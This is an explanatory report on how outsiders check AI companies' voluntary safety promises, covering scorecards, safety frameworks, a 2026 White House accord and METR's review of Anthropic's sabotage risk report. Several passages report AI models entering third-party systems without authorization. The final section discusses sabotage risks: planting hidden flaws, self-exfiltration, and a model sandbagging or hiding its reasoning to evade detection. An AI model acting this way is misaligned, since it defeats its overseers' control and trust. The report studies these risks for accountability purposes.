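# Independent monitoring of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments

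## What have AI companies promised, and what would count as keeping the promise?

Independent monitoring of AI companies' voluntary safety commitments means checking from outside a company whether it keeps its public promises about the dangers of its AI models. Since 2023, the leading developers have promised governments and the public that they will test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, report what they find and, in some cases, refuse to build a model they cannot make safe. There is no legal penalty for breaking most of these promises.

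A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise that a company chooses to make and that sets no penalty for breaking it. The promises that matter most come from *frontier developers*, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. An *independent evaluator* is a person or body outside the company that checks its models, practices or claims. Where no law applies, the main pressure on a company to keep its promises is its *reputational incentive*, meaning what it expects to gain or lose from how customers, staff, investors and governments judge its conduct. Those people can call a promise broken only if its wording makes clear what would break it, and much of the wording so far does not.

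### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies made a joint set of promises to the Biden administration: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments:

1. to red-team models, which means having staff and outside experts try to draw harmful behavior out of them;
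2. to work toward sharing information about risks with other companies and with governments;
3. to invest in security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need in order to copy it;
4. to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance with bounties;
5. to develop watermarks or similar means of recognizing AI-generated sound and images;
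6. to publish reports on what models can do, where they fail and what they are suitable for;
7. to prioritize research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. to build AI that helps with problems like climate change and cancer.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI). Apple followed in July 2024, bringing the total to 16 companies.

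The commitments about particular models apply only to some models. For the July signatories, these were models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 given as examples of that frontier. It is unclear whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day a company releases its next model. If it meant July 2023, the commitments cover nearly every flagship model since, but if it meant the release date, they don't cover a new model slightly weaker than the best on the market. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead applies the September signatories' commitments to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. That suits a firm such as Adobe, which may never beat the industry frontier, but it excludes any model that a company releases below its own flagship.

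The September text also adds qualifiers. Companies need to examine biological, cyber and other listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and they need to share information only as far as their contracts allow. Companies help set the terms of those contracts, so this exception could be wide.

An evaluator also has to decide which words count as the promise. The White House's fact sheet for the second round, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), describes testing of AI systems "before their release". The commitment that the companies accepted is to a red-teaming regime for major public releases within scope, and it does not specify timing, so a company that tested a model a month after launch would arguably have kept the commitment despite contradicting the fact sheet.

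The companies wrote that they intended the commitments to last until regulations on "substantially the same issues" came into force, and the administration called the commitments a bridge to government action. The text has no rule for deciding which regulations would end them, or whether a state or foreign law would count. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

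### The Seoul commitments and the companies' own frameworks

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organizations agreed to them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

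The signatories' main promise was to publish a *safety framework* by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which model capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company must set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. It must also explain how it will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model meets or exceeds them. "In the extreme", signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds. This is a *pause pledge*, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches a stated level of danger without adequate safeguards.

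The company decides for itself whether it has reached that point, because it has promised to go ahead only if it assesses "that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". It may also change its approach later if it publicly explains why. A company that loosens its framework and gives its reasons has therefore kept at least the letter of the Seoul promise, so an evaluator has to establish which version of the framework was in force at the time.

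Some frameworks are older than the Seoul summit, and the first dates from September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had proposed the idea of such policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

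The version of OpenAI's framework that METR reviewed is a fair example of how these documents work. OpenAI names areas of danger, such as biological and chemical weapons, and describes two levels of capability in each. At the "High" level, a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. At the "Critical" level, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient. For a model at the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release.

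Some frameworks bind companies much more than others. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Meta wrote that it "will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI, by contrast, outlined thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize", and it is hard to see how a company could break such a promise. Microsoft defined its thresholds in words to leave room for judgment, while xAI and Magic relied heavily on scores in standard tests. Numerical thresholds are easier to check because outsiders can rerun the tests, but the scores may be a poor measure of the danger.

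Some companies have since weakened their pause pledges. California and the European Union now have rules on safety frameworks, so these frameworks are no longer wholly voluntary for the largest developers.

### The White House accord of September 2026

The most recent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI in general). President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, together with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that the companies already took some of the steps in some form or had promised them before. A company could therefore keep parts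 of the accord without having changed anything because of it.

Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, although both had signed in 2023 and at Seoul, and Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the other companies agreed on the text. No company based outside the United States signed. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg circulated the draft himself, so Meta, one of the companies the accord covers, was also its chief author.

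The accord followed a run of incidents in which AI models got out of test environments and into other organizations' computers. Anthropic alone had reported four cases of its Claude models entering third-party systems without authorization, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounted. The four commitments, which the signatories call layers, bear the mark of those events. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives their wording at length. Each company is to:

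- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as their developers intend) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways";
- empower an internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended";
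- designate an independent committee of its board of directors to receive reports from all of these people and see that the company deals with what they find.

The whole accord runs to fewer than 400 words, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), so it has little room for definitions. In this report, an *audit* is a check of a company's claims or practices against a stated standard, using non-public information. The accord's standard is that the controls operate "as intended", presumably by the company. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that weak controls were operating as intended.

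The accord originally had no dates. On October 4 Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, in the account of Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, at the head of a government task force on AI. On December 3 the task force met the six companies, and the White House then published a timetable, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, set out:

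| Due by | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim for a first check, by an independent committee of the board, on whether the company is keeping the accord |

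The commitment in the last row is weaker than the others. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet, so a company whose committee has not met by the end of January can still say it aimed to. Auditors have no deadline for finishing any work. The order of the deadlines is also a little odd, since the auditors are to be in place a month before the minimum standards are.

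### Who checks, and what the public sees

None of these promises carries a penalty. Michigan Public (2023) noted that there was no exact outline of how the White House could hold companies to account, although the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, spoke of using every lever the administration had. When the Seoul commitments came out, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed them but told Computer Weekly (*AI Seoul Summit*) that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Trump called the 2026 accord "morally binding". The texts differ more on monitoring and publication.

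| Promise | Provision for monitoring | What companies agreed to publish |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | None | Reports on significant new models within scope, including safety tests |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | No outside monitor; companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | A safety framework, and information on how they carry it out, with exceptions |
| Companies' safety frameworks | Varies by company; all twelve that METR reviewed mention some form of oversight | The framework and its revisions |
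| White House accord, 2026 | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | A roadmap for controls; none of the four layers requires publication of audit findings |

The Seoul commitments allow broad exceptions to publication. A company need not publish anything that would increase risk, or that would reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and the company itself judges what is disproportionate. It should still share the details with "trusted actors" such as its home government, but readers of its website cannot tell whether it did.

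By this measure the accord improves on the 2023 promises, because it is the first joint promise to give an outside checker a definite role. But the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. Unless the companies publish more than they have agreed to, the public may learn that an audit took place without learning anything about its result.

### Sorting promises by how to check them

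Each of these texts contains many separate promises, and no single method will check them all. The evidence an evaluator needs depends mostly on whether a company promised a document, a procedure, a response to an event, or a result.

A promise to publish a document by a set date is the easiest to check, because anyone can look for the document. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list, records which Seoul signatories had published a safety framework when METR compiled it. Twelve had and six had not (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). The remaining two required judgment. IBM had summarized its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR counted neither as the promised kind of framework, one "focused on severe risks". Some of the twelve are also doubtful cases.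 METR found no capability thresholds in the documents from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia. The Seoul text calls for thresholds but allows companies to define them by other means, such as estimates of risk, so this omission alone does not settle whether the three kept their word. Checks like these are well suited to a *scorecard*, a published grading of several companies against the same criteria, mostly from public documents.

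Procedures are harder to check because they take place inside the company. In 2023 the signatories promised to limit access to model weights to people "whose job function requires it". That promise is quite precise, but to check it an evaluator would need the list of people with access, the logs of who used it, and enough knowledge of their jobs to say who needs it. A published policy shows only that a rule exists. The quality of the work also matters, because a company can keep a promise of external red-teaming with either three months of work by specialists or an afternoon's work by a contractor. An outside check of whether a company followed the procedures in its own safety framework is called a *compliance review*.

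A pause pledge requires nothing of a company until a model reaches a specified threshold. An evaluator therefore has to establish whether the model reached it and what the company then did. A company that has never paused may not have built a model dangerous enough to require it, may have built one and carried on, or may have run tests too weak to reveal what its model could do. Testers can easily underestimate a model if they do not try hard to bring out its full abilities, and METR found a commitment to try in only seven of the twelve frameworks. So the evaluator needs the test results, an account of how the testers got them, and the record of the decision that followed. Before a model reaches the threshold, an evaluator can confirm at most that the company is able to detect when one does.

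Companies also promise outcomes. The wording of the accord's clause on hacking can be read in two ways. If it means that models will not enter other people's systems, one incident breaks it. If it means only that companies will run controls with that aim, an incident shows that the controls failed once, but the company may still have kept its promise. Success is also harder to establish than failure, because a year without reported incidents is good evidence only if the company would have detected an incident and disclosed it.

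The commitments due by December 31 fall between these types. Whether a company has hired an auditor by that date is a matter of fact, like whether it has published a document. But a company could hire an auditor without naming the firm or describing its task, leaving outsiders with only the company's word.

### One sentence from 2023

In the seventh of the 2023 commitments, on societal risks, the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse and harm in a company's products. The same sentence also covers safety research, privacy, the protection of children, and work to "proactively manage the risks of AI".

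Wang and colleagues scored this commitment with four yes-or-no questions, one of which was whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams. They answered yes if the company's own public documents gave enough evidence. They did not write a separate question about managing risks proactively, perhaps because almost any company would pass it. They acknowledged that yes-or-no scoring discards information, but the commitment can't be checked without some conversion of this kind, because the 2023 text gives no criteria for deciding whether a company has done enough.

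The part about empowering teams, for example, includes no promise of a document and no date. An evaluator could accept a published description of the team's role as evidence, but a company can write one in a day without giving the team any power.

The phrase might be a promise about procedure, meaning that the team has enough people and money and reviews products before launch. The evaluator would then ask for the team's headcount and budget in 2023 and each year since, the rules on which launches need its review, and a sample of launch files to check whether the reviews took place. If the team had shrunk by half, the company would have to explain why, though it might answer that software now does part of the work.

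Under the most demanding reading, which is probably also the closest to the ordinary sense of "empower", a launch waits when the team objects to it. To test that, an evaluator would need a list of the team's objections and their outcomes, and would want to talk to team members without their managers present. An empty list could mean that the team had no worries or that it had learned not to raise them. One could also read the phrase as a promise of results, such as less abuse of the company's products. Testing that would require abuse figures from before and after 2023, and a way to separate the team's influence from everything else that changed.

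A company could pass on the first of these readings and fail on the third, so it and its critics could disagree about whether it had kept the promise and both be right. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. A checkable version of this promise might require the team to record its approval or objection before every major release, and the company to publish each year how many objections there were and how many releases went ahead despite them. Outsiders could check whether the figures were published, and someone with access to the files could check whether they were accurate.

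The signatories of the 2026 accord used the same verb when they agreed to "empower an internal team". This time the team has a specific job, to make sure the controls work, and there is a deadline for setting it up. The accord still doesn't define what the team can do if the rest of the company disagrees with it.

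## What can outsiders learn from public documents?

Anyone can read what AI companies publish, so most outside checking of their promises has started there. The usual method is a scorecard, which is cheap, covers many companies at once and requires nobody's permission. Scorecards work well for finding out whether a company has published something but much less well for finding out what it does, and the final percentage or letter grade usually mixes the two.

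### How a promise becomes a score

Wang and colleagues scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 White House commitments, using information they had gathered by December 31, 2024. Like most scorecards, theirs took five steps: splitting the promises into smaller questions, gathering evidence, scoring it, weighting the scores and publishing them. The commitment to protect model weights illustrates each step, and Anthropic's score on it depended on a close reading of one document.

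Wang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, or *indicators*. Three of these concern model weights. Does the company keep the weights in a secure environment? Does it have a program to detect insider threats, meaning staff who might steal or leak the weights? Does it give access only to people whose jobs require it?

The researchers then collected each company's blog posts, technical reports, model documentation and policies. To catch documents they had missed, they ran a standard query for each company and indicator through Perplexity, an AI search service. They did not count leaks or news reports as evidence. For example, their evidence for Anthropic on access to model weights was its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which described tools for managing access as part of the company's security standard.

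Two of the four authors scored every case separately and supplied a quotation for each score. Anthropic's final score on access to weights was zero because its policy did not specifically say that the access controls covered the weights. OpenAI got the point because it had described an internal service, AccessManager, that controls access to sensitive resources, including model weights. Both companies may well have restricted access in practice, and the scores differ because of what each had written down.

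Every indicator counts equally toward a company's total. Anthropic met two of the three indicators on model weights (67%) and 24 of the 30 overall (80%). OpenAI came first with 25 (83%), but one more explicit sentence in Anthropic's policy would have produced a tie.

Wang and colleagues also released all 480 scores, one for each company on each indicator, with a justification and any sources for each. This is the most useful part of the exercise, because a reader who thinks the zero for Anthropic is harsh can look up the reason and dispute it.

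The two scorers initially agreed on 363 of the 480 cases, or 75.6%, and all four authors discussed the rest. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but it is less impressive than it sounds, because two people awarding points at random to about half the cases would agree about half the time. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments and uneven documentation by the companies, which seems right. Still, roughly a quarter of the scores depended on a discussion that could have ended differently.

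### How the White House signatories scored

OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest at 13%. The mean is 53% in the latest version of Wang and colleagues' paper, although the abstract gives 52%.

Most of that small difference seems to come from how Palantir is scored, which also changes the study's best-known finding. According to the abstract, companies averaged 17% on protecting model weights and 11 of the 16 scored zero, including Palantir. In the detailed scoring table, Palantir gets full marks by default because, to the authors' knowledge, it does not develop frontier models. That raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. On either count, only five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) earned points for something they had disclosed, and none of them met all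 three indicators.

Default credit matters more for watermarking, where the average was 92%, the highest for any commitment. Half of the companies did not make models that generate sound or images, and they received full marks because they had nothing to watermark. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, so default credit accounts for only part of the high average, but the 92% does not measure how much watermarking companies do.

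The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of advanced AI. Members averaged 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Part of this gap is built into the scoring, because forum membership was the evidence for two indicators on sharing information, but those indicators can explain only about seven of the 34 percentage points. Some of the rest is probably because the commitments fit some companies poorly, since several of the lower scorers mostly use or sell other companies' models. Wang and colleagues recommend tailoring future commitments to a company's role.

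### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), has a wider scope. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. Its staff gather evidence on the leading developers, and outside experts assign grades based on it. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses evidence up to June 3.

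The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Besides public documents, the staff used news reports, outside tests of the models, and a 35-question survey sent to every company. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey.

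Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators within a domain. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain and then averaged the six domains, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A. The table gives the results alongside those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the summer edition, and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025).

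| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | Yes |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | Yes |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | No |
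| xAI | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) | No |

In the first edition of the Future of Life Institute's safety assessment, in 2024, Anthropic received the highest grade, a C, and the other five companies received a D+ or lower, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted as *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. No company has scored above C+ in any edition.

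The letter grades exaggerate some changes. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the last two editions because its score slipped by 0.03, to just under the 2.3 required for a C+. (One sentence in the institute's text gives the grade as C+, but the grade tables give a C, as does Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).) xAI's drop of half a point is harder to dismiss. DeepSeek's score nearly tripled in five months and then lost most of the gain, and it is hard to know how much of that reflects the company's conduct. Between the last two editions, the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use of AI, so scores could have changed even for companies that did nothing differently.

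Readers can also check the institute's text against its tables on existential safety, the weakest domain. The institute writes that "no company exceeds C-", but the top grade in every table is D+, which Anthropic and OpenAI share. The sentence is technically true, though it suggests that some company earned a C-. In Winter 2025 the top grade was a D, so the two leaders improved slightly. The reviewers still found "no explicit safety strategy" at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

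The grades for safety frameworks are the ones most relevant to promises, but a grade can rise even when a company weakens an important commitment. Anthropic's grade rose from C+ in Winter 2025 to B- in Summer 2026. In the same period, Anthropic weakened its pause pledge, one of its most important commitments, and one reviewer wrote that its retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers also credited Anthropic with the most detailed framework of the nine, including provisions for outside reviews. They can reasonably weigh these things against each other when they grade a framework as a whole, but someone who looked only at the grade would conclude that Anthropic's commitments had become stronger.

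### When a zero means silence

A scorer who finds no evidence that a company kept a commitment usually records a zero. But only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a low score may be keeping its word in private.

Salesforce, for example, reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises but received a zero for internal red-teaming, because its documents did not show that the exercises covered misuse, societal risks and national security, as the commitment requires. The score is a fair reading of the evidence, but it would be false to conclude from it that Salesforce did no internal red-teaming.

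Model weights are the hardest case, because a company that describes its defenses in detail may help a thief. The 17% average is therefore good evidence that companies disclose little about how they protect weights. It is also some evidence, though weak, that they protect them badly, because a company with strong security has some reason to advertise it. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending on weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it.

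Wang and colleagues reasonably argue that it is fair to judge companies on public evidence, because the companies made these promises publicly and have spoken in favor of transparency. Using only companies' own disclosures also lets each company control its score. And at least one company met each of the indicators on model weights, which suggests that others could say more without endangering their security. These are good reasons to ask companies to publish more, but a score of zero does not show that a company broke its promise.

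Points can also be misleading. Meta received one for protecting children because it works with Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, two organizations that fight child sexual abuse, but Wang and colleagues note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them, because the commitment did not define what protecting children would require. They also searched for company actions from the beginning of 2023 onward, some months before the first companies signed, so a point does not show that the commitment changed what a company did.

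The problem is smaller when a study measures disclosure itself, because a company's silence is then a failure to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on how much they reveal about how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) all ranked in the middle. The index suggests that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little incentive to seek a high one.

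Even these scores depend partly on how willing companies are to take part. Companies that wrote their own transparency reports and worked with the scorers to update their disclosures scored considerably higher. This could be because open companies are also more cooperative, or because cooperating helps a company find and present the facts that earn points.

Surveys fill in a little of what companies leave unsaid. In its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI disclosed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use" of a model. No other company explained how its outside tests related to its own use of a model before release. Meta and Google DeepMind gave details of how they handle whistleblowers. But the institute cannot verify the answers. It writes that it must assume companies' official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation.

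### The promise or the ideal

Scorecards also differ in what they compare a company with. Wang and colleagues compared companies with their own promises. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, did the same for the Seoul commitments in a tracker released days after the February 2025 deadline. It found that ten of the 16 original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitments. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six organizations received an F. The United Nations' telecommunications agency, the ITU, cited the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

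SaferAI, a French nonprofit that specializes in risk management, instead compares safety frameworks with an ideal, using 65 criteria. According to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), 0% on a criterion means that the framework does not mention the principle, and 100% means exemplary implementation. In July 2025, Anthropic scored highest, with 35%, followed by OpenAI (33%), Meta (22%), Google DeepMind (20%) and xAI (18%).

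SaferAI extended the method to twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which supports each of its 780 scores with quotations and reasons, and also suggests improvements. The criteria come from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, because people may expect a similar level of assurance from AI companies. That expectation is reasonable, but the Seoul signatories never promised to meet a nuclear operator's standards, so a company could score 35% and still have kept its Seoul commitments.

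The AI Safety Index also grades mostly against an ideal. Some of its indicators concern promises, including the Seoul commitments, but reviewers apply absolute standards of good practice, so an F does not mean that a company broke a commitment. Mistral and Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments but had not published safety frameworks by June 2026, while DeepSeek was not a signatory. An evaluator concerned only with broken promises would treat the two signatories quite differently from DeepSeek, yet DeepSeek and Mistral both received an F for safety frameworks and Z.ai received a D-. The institute reports that companies without a framework gained a little credit in that domain for signing safety commitments, so Mistral and Z.ai could have benefited from a promise whose main requirement they had not met.

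The choice of ideal matters even more for Chinese companies. The institute explains that these companies face binding rules and government standards, which may be one reason they make fewer voluntary commitments than American companies. It gives reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation so that they do not judge these companies by American habits alone. Reviewers still described Z.ai's deference to government guidance on existential safety as "complete passivity". They may be right, but they were judging how a company ought to behave, which is a different task from checking whether it has kept a promise.

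### Who decides what counts

Weights can change a ranking even when everyone accepts the individual scores. The White House study counts all 30 indicators equally in its company totals, so public reporting, with seven indicators, counts three and a half times as much as rewarding outsiders who report flaws, which has two. If the eight commitments count equally instead, the mean falls from 53% to 49%, and Microsoft moves ahead of Google into third place. Neither method is obviously correct, because the 2023 text does not rank the commitments, but few people would consider watermarking as important as testing whether a model can help with biological weapons.

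Existential safety makes up a sixth of the overall grade in the AI Safety Index. Without it, Anthropic's C+ would be a B-. The institute includes it on the grounds that planning for such risks has become urgent, as leading researchers have also argued. People who think the risk is remote will find the index too harsh, while those who think it is the main danger may want it to count for more than a sixth.

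Reviewers set the weights within each domain. This lets experts emphasize what they consider most important and prevents a company from earning a good grade by completing many trivial items. It also means that two reviewers can agree on every fact and still give different grades. The institute acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency.

Many of the people who choose the index's criteria also campaign on AI. The panel includes Sneha Revanur, who runs the youth advocacy group Encode, and David Krueger, who initiated a well-known statement on the risks of AI, alongside academics such as Stuart Russell. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organized by the Future of Life Institute itself, that called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. Another records whether a company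 answered the institute's survey. A company can decline to do either without breaking any promise. These indicators probably have little effect on the grade, since they are two of the ten in one of six domains, or about a thirtieth of the total if reviewers weigh everything evenly.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said the purpose of the first edition was "not to shame anybody". The institute says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and it publishes the evidence they saw. This is a partial answer, because reviewers with no financial interest in a company may still have strong views about the industry, but skeptics can at least use the published evidence to check the facts behind a grade.

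Letting companies grade themselves instead has a poor record. Meta claimed that publishing material about its models fulfilled its commitment to share information. Wang and colleagues gave no credit for that because they required sharing beyond public disclosure, though Meta earned points through its membership in the Frontier Model Forum. They were more positive about Anthropic's web page listing its commitments and the actions it has taken on each. An evaluator can use such a page to decide where to look, though it does not show that the company has kept its promises.

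### Why raters disagree

The same company can do well on one scorecard and badly on another. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center at the University of Cambridge, gave Google DeepMind 75% for its published safety policies, while SaferAI later gave it 20%. These scores don't really conflict, because the two groups assessed different things. The Cambridge researchers assessed companies' responses to a range of practices that the British government had recommended in 2023, including controls on training data. SaferAI rates policies on one of those practices, responsible capability scaling. Google DeepMind had lost points mainly on that practice in the Cambridge assessment, because it had not yet published a policy on it.

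Researchers have studied this problem for longer in ratings of corporate sustainability, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (2022), by Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, compared six major rating agencies and found an average correlation of 0.54 between their ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Differences in how the agencies measured the same topic accounted for 56% of the disagreement, differences in which topics they covered for 38%, and differences in how they weighted topics for 6%.

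These proportions may not apply to AI scorecards, but the categories do. The two scores for Google DeepMind differ mainly in scope, and so do IBM's. IBM scored 53% on the White House commitments, far below Anthropic. But in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, IBM was one of the two most open developers of open models, while Anthropic was in the middle of the index.

Disagreements over measurement are more troubling because they concern the same question. METR counted Meta and xAI among the Seoul signatories that had published a safety framework, while the Midas Project listed both as falling short. METR checked whether a suitable document existed, whereas the Midas Project checked whether the company had kept every part of the promise. A journalist could accurately report that Meta had met the Seoul deadline or that it had failed to keep the Seoul commitments, depending on the source.

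The ratings from SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute allow a closer comparison, because the institute's own panel scores safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators. In July 2025, SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. In December, the institute's panel gave Google DeepMind a C+ and Meta a D+. Some of the difference may be due to revisions the companies made to their frameworks in the five months between, but some very likely came from the graders.

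Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon also found a "rater effect", in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave on individual topics. A reviewer who trusts Anthropic, or distrusts Meta, could easily do the same when the documents are vague. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't test for this or see how widely the seven reviewers differed. Publishing the grades without names would allow both checks, but the panel is so small that readers might guess who gave which grade.

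## What do evaluators find when a company lets them inside?

An evaluator who wants to see more than a company publishes needs the company's permission. METR has had it several times since 2025, most often from Anthropic. It usually started from a *risk report*, a company's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose, and then published a review of it. METR has generally agreed with Anthropic that the danger was low, but in two reviews from 2026 it found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish that. In November 2026, Anthropic left most of the evidence that METR had found most informative out of a published assessment.

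### Reviewing a company's own argument

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) concluded that the risk of sabotage by the models Anthropic had deployed by that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". Sabotage here means a model acting on its own, against its developers' intentions, in a way that contributes to a later catastrophe, for instance by planting hidden flaws in software or copying itself out of the company's control.

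METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) shows how such a review works. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of its own internal review, sample data from its alignment tests, and the evidence it had used to determine that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds. METR also interviewed key employees. Near the start, METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that it expected its verdict to depend on, and asked the company to confirm them. It then followed up on some of the answers and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or its supporting documents. METR published the checklist but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

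METR rated 16 of the report's claims on their reasoning, evidence and whether it agreed with them. It agreed with 14, including the overall conclusion. It "mostly" agreed with the other two, which were that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and that it was unlikely to have stable, dangerous goals. The disagreements were often about the argument's logic. For example, Anthropic argued that a model would gain little by pretending to be weak, because people would then use it less and give it fewer chances to do harm. METR replied that a misaligned model might accept this to avoid detection and wait for a better opportunity. It classed this disagreement as minor and very unlikely to change the conclusion.

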